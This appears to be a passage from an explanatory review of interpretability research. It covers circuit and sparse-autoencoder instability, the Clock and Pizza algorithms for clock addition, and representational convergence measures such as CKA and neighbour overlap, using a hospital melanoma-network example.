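Nobody can search a language model this way, but researchers can vary the method and see whether the explanation changes. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did this for GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task. Mahale had regulation in mind, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of reasonable settings, such as how to switch a part off and how to score the result. For each of the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, Mahale used a fixed rule to derive a statement about which layers contributed most and how widely the circuit was spread.

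Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement credited early layers, and the next most common credited late ones. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Some of this disagreement is due to circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of equal size, statements about the layers alone still differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The method therefore detects something real about the network, but two auditors using it could easily reach contradictory conclusions.

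Makou and colleagues found much less disagreement when they kept the method fixed and varied only how common the words in the examples were. The networks had to continue a repeated sequence, giving "D" after seeing "A B C D" and later "A B C". Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of its circuits were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the method picks from a family of interchangeable circuits.

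The behaviour of Mahale's circuits was almost uncorrelated, so they were not interchangeable. The difference most likely arose because Mahale varied the method itself. If so, auditors could agree more often by all using the same method, but that method could still be wrong.

A circuit can also be stable without explaining much. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether circuits are consistent (the same parts matter across examples of a task) and specific (those parts matter more for that task than for others). They studied five models on six tasks, including addition and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they picked the 10% of parts that mattered most, then defined the task's circuit as every part picked in at least half the examples.

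| Parts | Share of an example's parts that are in the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole blocks of units | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single units | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The same large parts of a model matter from one example to the next, but the model needs most of them for every task. Knowing that they matter for addition therefore explains little about how the model adds. Single units are much more specific to a task, but few of them matter from one example to the next, so a list of them describes the task poorly.

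The circuit depended on the method here too. Li and Subramani scored large parts in two ways, and the two resulting circuits for the same task shared 23% of the parts that appeared in either. The circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks shared 56%.

In a second experiment, Yavuz asked models two-step questions, such as one that requires going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Copying the activity of 12 units from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the models prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units on about ten questions per model. Of the questions whose answers changed when all 12 units were copied, two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer on 3 of 10 in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third. This happened for 13 of the 15 questions on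 which a model was less sure of its answer, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it was more sure. Yavuz chose the cutoff between less sure and more sure after seeing some of the results, so this only suggests that explanations of confident answers are closer to unique.

### Sparse autoencoders and their seeds

Single units are often hard to interpret because one unit may respond to several unrelated things, a problem that Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe as a major challenge for the field. A sparse autoencoder tries to solve it by splitting a layer's activity into features. It is a second, simpler network with two stages. The encoder turns the activity into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder gives each feature a direction and adds them up:

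rebuilt activity = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + constant

Here z₁ is the strength of feature 1 and d₁ is its direction. Training makes the rebuilt activity as close as possible to the original while keeping most strengths at zero. The full set of features is called a dictionary. One dictionary for GPT-2 has 16,384 features, and at most 64 are active at a time. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature and name it based on them, for example "percentage signs".

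Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the autoencoders' random seed. Any difference between the resulting dictionaries of features therefore came from the autoencoders. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both within about 46 degrees of those of a single feature in the other dictionary. Only 30% of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, and 42% for a much smaller model, with dictionaries of 32,000. Many unshared features had clear meanings, so a single dictionary leaves out features that a researcher might care about.

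The features that do recur seem to be more important. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They used smaller dictionaries and compared only decoder directions, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 30%. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were more often about fragments of spelling.

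The unstable features did not recur individually, but as a group they covered much the same range of activity in every run, so even they weren't just noise. Similarly, two surveyors can map the same field using different axes, one measuring north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

Larger dictionaries trained from different seeds share a smaller percentage of their features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports that two such dictionaries matched on 91.8% of features at a size of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. But the number of matched features rose from 470 to 17,856. This fits the paper's theory that a model has a fixed set of basic features and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common.

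One proof shows that if a fixed set of directions (a "dictionary") can describe all of a model's activity exactly, using only a few directions at a time and in enough different combinations, then no other dictionary is as efficient. Whether real models meet these conditions is an open question. There is some evidence for uniqueness: in dictionaries of 4,096 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every one of five larger dictionaries. This evidence comes from only two models, both of which turn text into vectors for uses such as search.

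Training the tool differently can also help. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on large weights, and the proportion of features shared between seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also disabled about 90% of the features, so much of the gain may come from the smaller dictionary. But the number of shared features seems to have risen too, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

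### What this means for studying networks one at a time

Studying each network separately is not by itself a firm basis for trusting its predictions. Suppose two teams examine the hospital's network B. One reports that B reacts to the colour purple around a lesion, and the other that B reacts to any line drawn around it. If surgeons at the hospital's usual clinics always mark lesions in purple, both explanations fit every photograph tested so far. But they predict different errors at a clinic that uses black pens. The hospital has studied B separately, as step 3 of the argument requires, and still doesn't know how B will behave at that clinic.

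One reply is that several explanations are fine if they predict equally well. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but predict the same results. Some variety is unavoidable, because an explanation depends on the level of detail the researcher chooses. Sun and Toneva note that even the circuit counts as an explanation of itself. If every explanation of B that survives testing predicts the same answers at the new clinic, the hospital doesn't need to choose between them.

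But explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree elsewhere. When both inputs to the XOR network above are 0.5, P + Q is 0, so the researcher who kept P and Q would predict "no". R − 2S is 1, so the other researcher would predict "yes". The whole network outputs 1, so the explanation based on P and Q is wrong here, even though it was right on all four original inputs.

Another reply is that stricter criteria can reduce the number of explanations. Simplicity is not enough. Both circuits in the XOR network have two units, and in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the simplest didn't leave a single explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In the XOR network, this would rule out both short explanations in favour of a longer one, that the network computes the answer in two ways and adds the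 results. The longer explanation also gives the right answer when both inputs are 0.5. Accounting for everything left out would be far harder for a large model.

The hospital can more easily look for cases where the explanations disagree and run B on them. It could recolour the ink in a few hundred old photographs from purple to black and see whether B's answers change. If they stay the same, the team that blamed the colour is probably wrong. An explanation that neither team has thought of might still fit all the results.

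## Testing for a shared mechanism in networks trained to do arithmetic

Researchers can more easily tell whether two networks share a mechanism when the task has a complete mathematical description and a computer can run every possible input. Addition on a clock face meets both conditions. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 5 is 3, because the count starts again after 12. Much of the research uses a 59-hour clock, numbered 0 to 58. A network receives two of these numbers and has to output the hour on which their sum falls, so 40 + 30 gives 11. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, but researchers have still changed their minds about whether networks with different architectures answer them in the same way.

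### One method, many versions

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer added numbers on a 113-hour clock. It placed each number on several circles at once and added the angles on each. Each circle has a frequency k, the number of places a number moves around the circle when 1 is added to it. With k = 1 the numbers run around the circle in order, and with k = 5 each number is five places after the previous one.

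*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended this explanation to other groups. A group is a set of reversible operations in which doing one and then another always amounts to a single operation in the set, such as the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. Clock addition is also a group, since turning the hand by a hours and then b hours is the same as turning it by a + b. Every finite group has a short list of irreducible representations, which are basic ways of assigning a matrix (a grid of numbers) to each operation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. For the clock, the matrices are rotations, with one representation for each frequency.

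The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for a and b.
2. Multiply them.
3. Score every possible answer by how well its matrix matches the product, and pick the highest.

Chughtai and colleagues checked for the algorithm on seven groups and two architectures, a transformer and a plain network with one hidden layer, using four seeds each. All the networks fitted it. In the card-shuffling network they studied most closely, two matrix versions accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and removing the rest did not make the predictions worse.

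But networks differed in which versions they learned, even when only the random seed changed. In 50 such runs on card shuffles, networks most often learned two versions and sometimes more. Transformers consistently learned fewer versions than plain networks. The researchers concluded that networks share principles (the weak form of the universality hypothesis) but not particular features and circuits (the strong form). Predicting which versions a network will learn in a given training run is an open problem, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026).

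*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) soon disputed even the shared algorithm. It examined networks trained on shuffles of five and six cards and argued that they sort the shuffles into families called cosets, such as the 24 shuffles of five cards that move the top card to third place. A shuffle can be identified from enough of the families it belongs to.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both explanations left out part of the structure. The networks' matrices rearrange a small set of points. In the most common version for five cards, the set is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and the matrices rearrange them just as the shuffles rearrange the cards, so they also carry information about where each card goes.

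They then used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network, as Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had done for finding the largest of four numbers. The method proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on five-card shuffles, about three times faster than running every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful bound. For the remaining 55%, a low bound could mean that the network works differently or that it is a noisy version of the same mechanism. An explanation meant for all these networks therefore had to be tested on each one separately.

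### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks could differ in more than their choice of circles. They compared two small transformers on the 59-hour clock. Model B had ordinary attention, which can adjust how much information it passes between the two numbers' positions. In Model A, they fixed the attention so that it always added the information from the two positions in the same proportions. Both models answered every question correctly.

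Both place a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle and b at (cos wb, sin wb), where w = 2πk/59. The "Clock" algorithm, which Nanda's group had found, multiplies the coordinates:

cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb = cos w(a + b)

sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb = sin w(a + b)

This gives a point at the angle of the sum. To score a possible answer c, the network multiplies the coordinates of this point by those of c and adds the results:

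Clock score = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

Attention is what makes the multiplication easy, and Model A's is fixed. But Model A can easily average the two points, which gives their midpoint:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The line from the centre through this midpoint is at half the angle of the sum, so the network still has to double the angle. It can do so approximately because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. Applied to the midpoint's coordinates, this gives roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b). The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. Scoring c as before gives

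Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The name "Pizza" comes from the midpoints, which lie inside the circle, where each answer has its own pair of opposite slices.

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 40 + 11 on a circle with k = 1, the two numbers are 29 places apart, almost opposite each other, so the factor is cos(88.5°), or 0.027. The Clock algorithm gives the right answer, 51, a score of 1, which is 0.0057 higher than the scores for 50 and 52. The Pizza algorithm gives 51 a score of 0.027, which is only 0.00015 higher than the scores for 50 and 52. A disturbance nearly 40 times smaller than Clock can tolerate could therefore make Pizza choose the wrong answer. For 20 + 22, the factor is 0.994, so Pizza does almost as well as Clock.

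Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle may be close together on another. Model A's three main circles have frequencies of 3, 17 and 44. For 40 + 11, their factors are 0.08, 0.44 and 0.39.

Zhong and colleagues tested the formulas by removing all but one circle from each model. Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero when a and b were certain distances apart. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in Model A's scores with one circle left, and the Clock formula about 75%. Model B's accuracy did not depend on the distance between a and b. With three circles left, Model A was 91.4% accurate and Model B 100%.

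They also trained many transformers with attention set at points between fixed and ordinary. Networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention became more adjustable, and wider networks switched at a point closer to ordinary attention. Architecture did not completely determine the algorithm, since after several tries they found a very wide transformer with ordinary attention that met their definition of Pizza. Most networks seemed to use neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers represented the numbers on clear circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

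### The case that the two are one

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. That algorithm is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a problem on a large clock into problems on smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, so each hour on a 91-hour clock has a unique pair of remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 0 and 1, the hour must be 14.

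This doesn't work exactly on a 59-hour clock, because 59 is prime, but a network can approximate it. On a circle with k = 15, adding 4 to a number moves it 60 places, which is one full turn plus one place. A unit that responds most strongly to 20 on this circle therefore responds almost as strongly to 16 and 24, and a little less to 12 and 28. Its response narrows the answer to a set of hours, which the researchers call an approximate coset. Other circles give different sets, and the network picks the hour that best fits them all. The researchers call this method the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

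The theory predicts how many circles a network needs. With m circles, the right answer gets a total score of m, but a wrong answer could come close if it happens to do well on every circle. Suppose the clock has n hours and training picks frequencies at random. The researchers estimate that the right answer will beat every other by at least δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

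For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.156, this becomes m > ln n, where ln n is 4.1 for a 59-hour clock and 8.5 for a 4,999-hour clock. The derivation involves several approximations, and other choices of ρ and δ give other numbers, so these values are less certain than the prediction that the number of circles can grow as slowly as the logarithm of n.

The researchers counted the frequencies in plain networks trained on clocks of up to 4,999 hours and transformers trained on clocks of up to 4,013. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely, with one clear exception. Plain networks with one hidden layer and a fixed code for each number, rather than a learned one, use about n/2 frequencies for an n-hour clock. Adding a layer or letting the network learn its codes reduces this to a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

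To test the account inside the networks, the researchers replaced the input to each unit with the simple wave that fitted it best and checked whether the network still answered correctly. They tested networks with one to four layers under many combinations of training settings, using ten seeds for each combination. Accuracy stayed at 100% in a large share of cases, although transformers needed more complicated waves after the first layer. The researchers also attribute the lack of clear circles in some networks to plots that combined an axis from one circle with an axis from another, which produces a tangled curve.

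This account still allowed Clock and Pizza to be different circuits. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, went further and argued that the circuits are equivalent too. They took all the units in the first layer after attention that respond to the same frequency and recorded their joint activity for each of the 3,481 questions. Each question gives one point, and together the points form a shape. A typical unit computes

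cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are offsets that training sets for each unit. The researchers proved that if φ equals ψ in every unit, the points lie on a flat disc and correspond to the Pizza midpoints. If the offsets are independent, the points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps a and b separate. The circle that the Clock algorithm predicts cannot appear at this stage.

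They applied this test to the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, the Clock network and the Pizza network. The activity of both networks formed the same kind of disc, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in each.

They then trained 703 networks of each of four architectures: the transformers with fixed attention, the transformers with ordinary attention, plain networks that add the codes for a and b together, and plain networks that receive the codes side by side. For each unit, they found the question that activated it most. In the transformers and the adding networks, a and b were usually equal or nearly equal in that question. In the side-by-side networks, it could be almost any question. They compared the distributions of these questions using a standard measure of distance, where 0 means identical. The transformers were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while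 the side-by-side networks were 0.17 to 0.29 from the rest. In a separate comparison, with 100 seeds for each model, they identified shapes by counting their holes. The first layer usually formed a disc in three of the architectures and a torus in the side-by-side networks.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of transformer begin the calculation in nearly the same way, but weaker evidence that they finish it in the same way. The small differences between them were statistically significant, and one of the original measures, which compares how sensitive the output is to a and to b, still separated them fairly well. Some first-layer units in the transformers with ordinary attention also had an extra term of the kind found in the Clock score.

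The side-by-side networks are a harder case. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count them as sharing the mechanism because a disc is a flattened torus, but flattening can lose information. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. The midpoint of each pair is the centre, so the disc, unlike the torus, cannot distinguish 1 + 7 (which is 8) from 2 + 8 (which is 10). A definition of "the same" that covers both shapes is too loose for someone who wants to know which questions are difficult for a network.

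### Whether the lower-level differences affect errors

Two networks can therefore share an algorithm and still implement it differently. McCracken and colleagues relate this to the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and how it physically implements that algorithm. Someone relying on a network needs to know whether differences in algorithm or implementation change which inputs it gets wrong.

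Neither Model A nor Model B makes any errors in normal use, but they behave differently when they are damaged. With only one circle left, Model A fails completely when a and b are certain distances apart, while Model B shows no such pattern. The later discovery that both networks form a disc doesn't overturn this result, because it concerns the shape of their activity and not their errors.

Even two Pizza networks can be fragile on different questions. If Model A's three main circles count equally, the Pizza formula gives the least support to pairs 26 or 29 hours apart. For those pairs, the three circles' factors add up to about 0.9, compared with 3 when a equals b. For a network with frequencies of 6, 29 and 34, the weakest pairs would be 13 or 15 hours apart. Frequencies vary with the seed, so a warning about pairs 29 hours apart that is right for one network might not hold for another.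 But the same formula applies to both, and a computer can read each network's frequencies from its weights.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, deliberately changed the implementation while keeping the algorithm the same. (Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training examples.) They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units to do arithmetic on a 31-hour clock. Under ordinary training, some units get a much weaker learning signal than others and end up almost unused. In a second version, the researchers made the signal equally strong for every unit in the first layer. Both versions added angles on circles, but the second used far more units to do it.

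| | Ordinary training | Equal signals |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of units in use, out of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Test accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Units removed, most damaging first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of units removable, weakest first, with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Passes through the data needed to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 |

The test error was 0.2% for one version and 2.4% for the other, so sharing an algorithm did not guarantee a similar error rate. The gap disappeared in much wider networks, where both versions reached 99.8% accuracy. The other rows matter to anyone who plans to alter a network after testing it. An engineer who shrinks a network by deleting its weakest units could safely remove half the units from the ordinary version, but doing the same to the other version would ruin it. The engineer could not have predicted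 this difference just from knowing that both versions add angles on circles.

### How far results on arithmetic reach

Clock addition is close to an ideal case for finding a shared mechanism, because researchers knew the mathematics in advance and could run every input. They still disagreed for years about whether the networks were alike, partly over the networks themselves and partly over what to count as the same. Recognising melanomas is a harder case, because nobody has a comparable list of possible algorithms for it.

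The negative findings probably carry over better than the positive ones. If changing the seed can change the circuits in a network this simple, the hospital can't assume that retraining network A will reproduce A's circuits. A shared way of adding hours is much weaker evidence that A and B share a way of judging lesions. Large networks may not even add hours in the same way. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work showing that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses a single base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and times of day.

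The most important difference is that clock addition has one right answer for every possible input, and the successful networks agree on nearly all of them. Distribution shift can't arise, because every possible input is made up of numbers on the clock. Two fully accurate networks can differ only in how they compute the same function. A and B, by contrast, compute different functions that happen to give equally good results on the hospital's photographs.

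## Testing for shared representations and circuits in large models

Researchers mostly study large networks by comparing their representations, because they can't check them against a known formula the way they could with clock addition. They give two networks the same inputs and test whether both arrange them in the same way. Networks trained on very different data often look alike by this test. But the degree of similarity depends on what the researchers measure, and two networks with similar representations can still differ in what they can do.

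### Two ways to compare representations

A unit in one network has no natural counterpart in another, so most measures compare networks by which inputs they represent as similar, rather than unit by unit. Real representations use hundreds or thousands of numbers for each input, but suppose for simplicity that two networks each represent a photograph by a single number.

| Photograph | Network 1 | Network 2 |
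|---|---|---|
| Mole 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mole 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mole 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Melanoma 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Melanoma 2 | 101 | 103 |
| Melanoma 3 | 103 | 101 |

Some measures compare the overall geometry. A common one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares networks by how similarly each represents the photographs in every pair. Here it gives 0.999 out of a possible 1, because both networks separate moles widely from melanomas, and that gap outweighs everything else.

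Other measures compare nearest neighbours. Researchers choose a number k, list the k nearest neighbours of each input in each network, and calculate

overlap = average over all inputs of (neighbours in both lists) / k

With k = 1, the overlap is 0, because every photograph has a different nearest neighbour in each network. Mole 1's nearest neighbour, for example, is mole 2 in network 1 and mole 3 in network 2. With k = 2, the overlap is 1, because in both networks every photograph's two nearest neighbours are the other two of its kind. The networks therefore separate moles from the other photographs in the same way, but differ in which moles they place closest together.

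Two unrelated representations can overlap by chance. For n inputs, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), which is 0.4 for k = 2 and six photographs.

### The Platonic hypothesis and a correction for size

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks grow and train on more data, their representations become more alike and converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network has seen only text and another only images. The name refers to Plato's idea that the objects we perceive are shadows of ideal forms. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and compared the resulting representations. The representations of more capable language models were more similar to those of the vision models.

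If all strong networks end up with the same representation, the lack of a general theory matters less, because a discovery about one network's representation would apply to the others.

Larger networks can also get higher scores by chance, partly because they are wider, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. If two representations consist of unrelated random numbers, with d units each and n inputs, their CKA is about d/(n + d) instead of 0. With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.8 for 4,096. Activity in real networks varies in fewer independent ways than random numbers do, so the inflation is smaller, but it still grows with width. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance level, about 1% for 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, doesn't depend on width.

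Depth inflates both kinds of score. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances to match well by luck, just as the best of 1,000 tested networks can score well by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by shuffling the captions, so that each picture gets a random caption. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. They repeat the whole calculation for many shuffles, including the search for the best pair of layers, and find a threshold that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. The corrected score is

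(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or 0 if the original score is below the threshold. For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs, each of a vision model and a language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but most of the evidence for a shared overall geometry had come from the size of the networks. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs they represent as near each other.

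### Agreement about neighbours and agreement about distances

Neighbour overlap is a local measure that depends only on which inputs are close, whereas CKA is global and also depends on how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a global measure that ignores the exact distances. This measure is the share of links that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs.

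In the example above, network 1 links mole 1 to mole 2, mole 2 to mole 3, mole 3 to melanoma 1, melanoma 1 to melanoma 2, and melanoma 2 to melanoma 3. Network 2 also has five links, but only two are the same as network 1's (mole 2 to mole 3, and melanoma 2 to melanoma 3), so the score is 0.4.

The same 204 pairs of models all scored above chance on this global measure after the correction for size. Pairs that shared more neighbours nearly always shared more links too. Agreement about which inputs belong together therefore extends beyond close neighbours.

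You and colleagues then made a shared neighbour or link count for less if the two networks disagreed about its length. At one setting, a 10% difference in length reduced the weight to about 39%, and the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for links. At a setting ten times stricter, both scores fell to less than 6% of their original values. Some fall was inevitable because the weights can only lower a score. The advantage of more capable models also shrank as the settings became stricter, which is more informative. Stronger models agree more about which inputs are related, but there is much less evidence that they are converging on the same distances.

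Both corrections used the original 1,024 pictures, so a picture's 10 nearest neighbours are about 1% of the collection. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that a collection this small tests only broad categories. In a small collection, the nearest match for a photograph of a car may be any other car. In a huge collection, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

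Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million pictures and kept k at 10. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%, which is still far above chance but is very little agreement. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 35% to 62% in the larger collections. When the researchers instead let k grow with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%, agreement between text and images remained stable. Whether these models agree depends on k, as it does for the two networks in the table, which agree for k = 2 and disagree for k = 1.

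Poor captions don't seem to be the whole cause, although short ones leave out much of what a picture shows. In a test with longer captions, agreement about the order of distances stopped improving at 100 to 250 words, where it was 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision models.

Researchers also disagree about whether the trend is continuing. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests were not much more similar to vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues for newer models, provided the captions are clean and informative. But it too finds much less agreement between separately trained text and image models than between models of the same kind.

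The hospital's A and B are both image networks, so the higher figures are more relevant to them. Even then, two networks would differ on roughly 40% to 65% of a photograph's nearest neighbours in a large collection.

### Similar networks can be equally wrong

A shared representation might still be poor. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that networks share a structure from the claims that this structure is accurate and that it is becoming more accurate. Huh and colleagues expected that if networks were converging on reality, more similar networks would perform better.

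That link can break, as Umar and Laio (2026) found in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*. They trained pairs of identical small networks on separate samples from the same source. The right answer was a weighted sum of 200 inputs plus random noise. For linear networks with more examples than inputs, they derived the correlation between what the two networks learn:

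correlation = S / (S + 1/(r − 1))

S is the strength of the signal relative to the noise, and r is the number of examples divided by the number of inputs. With 400 examples, r is 2, so the correlation is 0.5 if S is 1 and 0.83 if S is 5. Yet both pairs of networks have the same average error on new cases. This comparison is a little unfair because a stronger signal also makes the right answers vary more, so an error of the same size matters less.

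Another of their experiments avoids this problem by training two networks, one linear and one ReLU, on the same data. The linear network was more accurate, as expected when the true rule is a weighted sum. But the ReLU network's representation was more informative, in the sense that its neighbours were a better guide to the linear network's neighbours than the reverse. All these networks were small, so the results might not hold for large models.

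Networks can be similar even when they have learned very little. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* compares Transformers with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, on artificial tasks. It reports moderate CKA similarity between the architectures when all the models performed near chance. The similarity may come from shared rules of thumb or from patterns in the data.

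Researchers can also make models' representations more similar without building a more capable model. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text model with 109 million weights that learned by matching different views of the same content. It scored higher on the paper's measure of alignment than language models 660 times its size. The paper also proves that this kind of training gives text and image models the same representation, up to a rotation, if both kinds of data show the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of it. The theorem doesn't ensure that two models will stay alike on data that breaks these assumptions.

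If A and B both rely on ink, their representations could be very similar. That similarity wouldn't help the hospital predict how well either one would do at a clinic where surgeons don't mark lesions.

### The last digit of a number

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models represent numbers, shows in more detail how a shared pattern can mislead. The models studied have a separate token for each whole number from 0 to 999. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as the model's first representation of it. Fu, Zhou and colleagues looked for patterns that repeat as one counts upwards through these embeddings. If the embeddings contain a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, the analysis shows a spike at a period of 10.

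Spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system tested, including Transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, newer architectures such as Mamba, and older word embeddings such as GloVe. Even a count of how often each number appears in the training text had the same spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

It is tempting to conclude that all these systems represent the last digit, which is the remainder after division by 10. Fu and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the last digit from a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding. They scored it by

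κ = (accuracy − 0.1) / 0.9

so that guessing gives 0% and perfect accuracy gives 100%. They trained four architectures on the same 10 billion tokens, using one or both of two training methods, Muon and AdamW. Three of the models had about 320 million weights, and the LSTM, an older recurrent network, had 232 million.

| Architecture | κ with Muon | κ with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85% | 72% |
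| Gated DeltaNet | 78% | 70% |
| Mamba-2 | 77% | 80% |
| LSTM | not reported | about 0% |

A κ of 85% means the probe got 86.5% of last digits right. On the LSTM, the probe got about 10% right, no better than guessing, although the LSTM had a larger spike than the Transformer. The researchers trained the LSTM with AdamW, so the fair comparison is with the AdamW figures of 72% and 70%, not the higher Muon figures, but the gap is still very large.

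### Why the spike is not enough

An invented embedding shows how this can happen. Suppose a model represents each number n from 0 to 999 by a single value:

value = 5 × (last digit) + B × (the number without its last digit)

In 247, the last digit is 7 and the rest is 24. If B is 0.03, the value is 35 + 0.72, or 35.72. Numbers ending in 7 have values between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 have values between 40 and 43. A probe can place cutoffs between these groups and get every last digit right.

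If B is 50, the value for 247 is 35 + 1,200, or 1,235. The numbers now lie along the line in their ordinary order, so their last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times. A linear probe can cut the line into at most ten stretches and give each stretch one digit, so it can get at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers right, or 10.9%.

Yet the spike is the same size in both cases, because it depends on how far apart the averages of the ten groups are. Changing B moves all ten averages by the same amount, so the gaps between them stay the same. It also changes the spread within each group, which the spike doesn't measure. In the LSTM, this spread hides the differences between last digits.

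The spike is necessary because without it the ten averages would be identical, and the standard probe that Fu and colleagues used could not beat chance. They say this of all linear probes, which is slightly too strong, because one with a hand-picked cutoff can sometimes beat chance even when the averages are equal.

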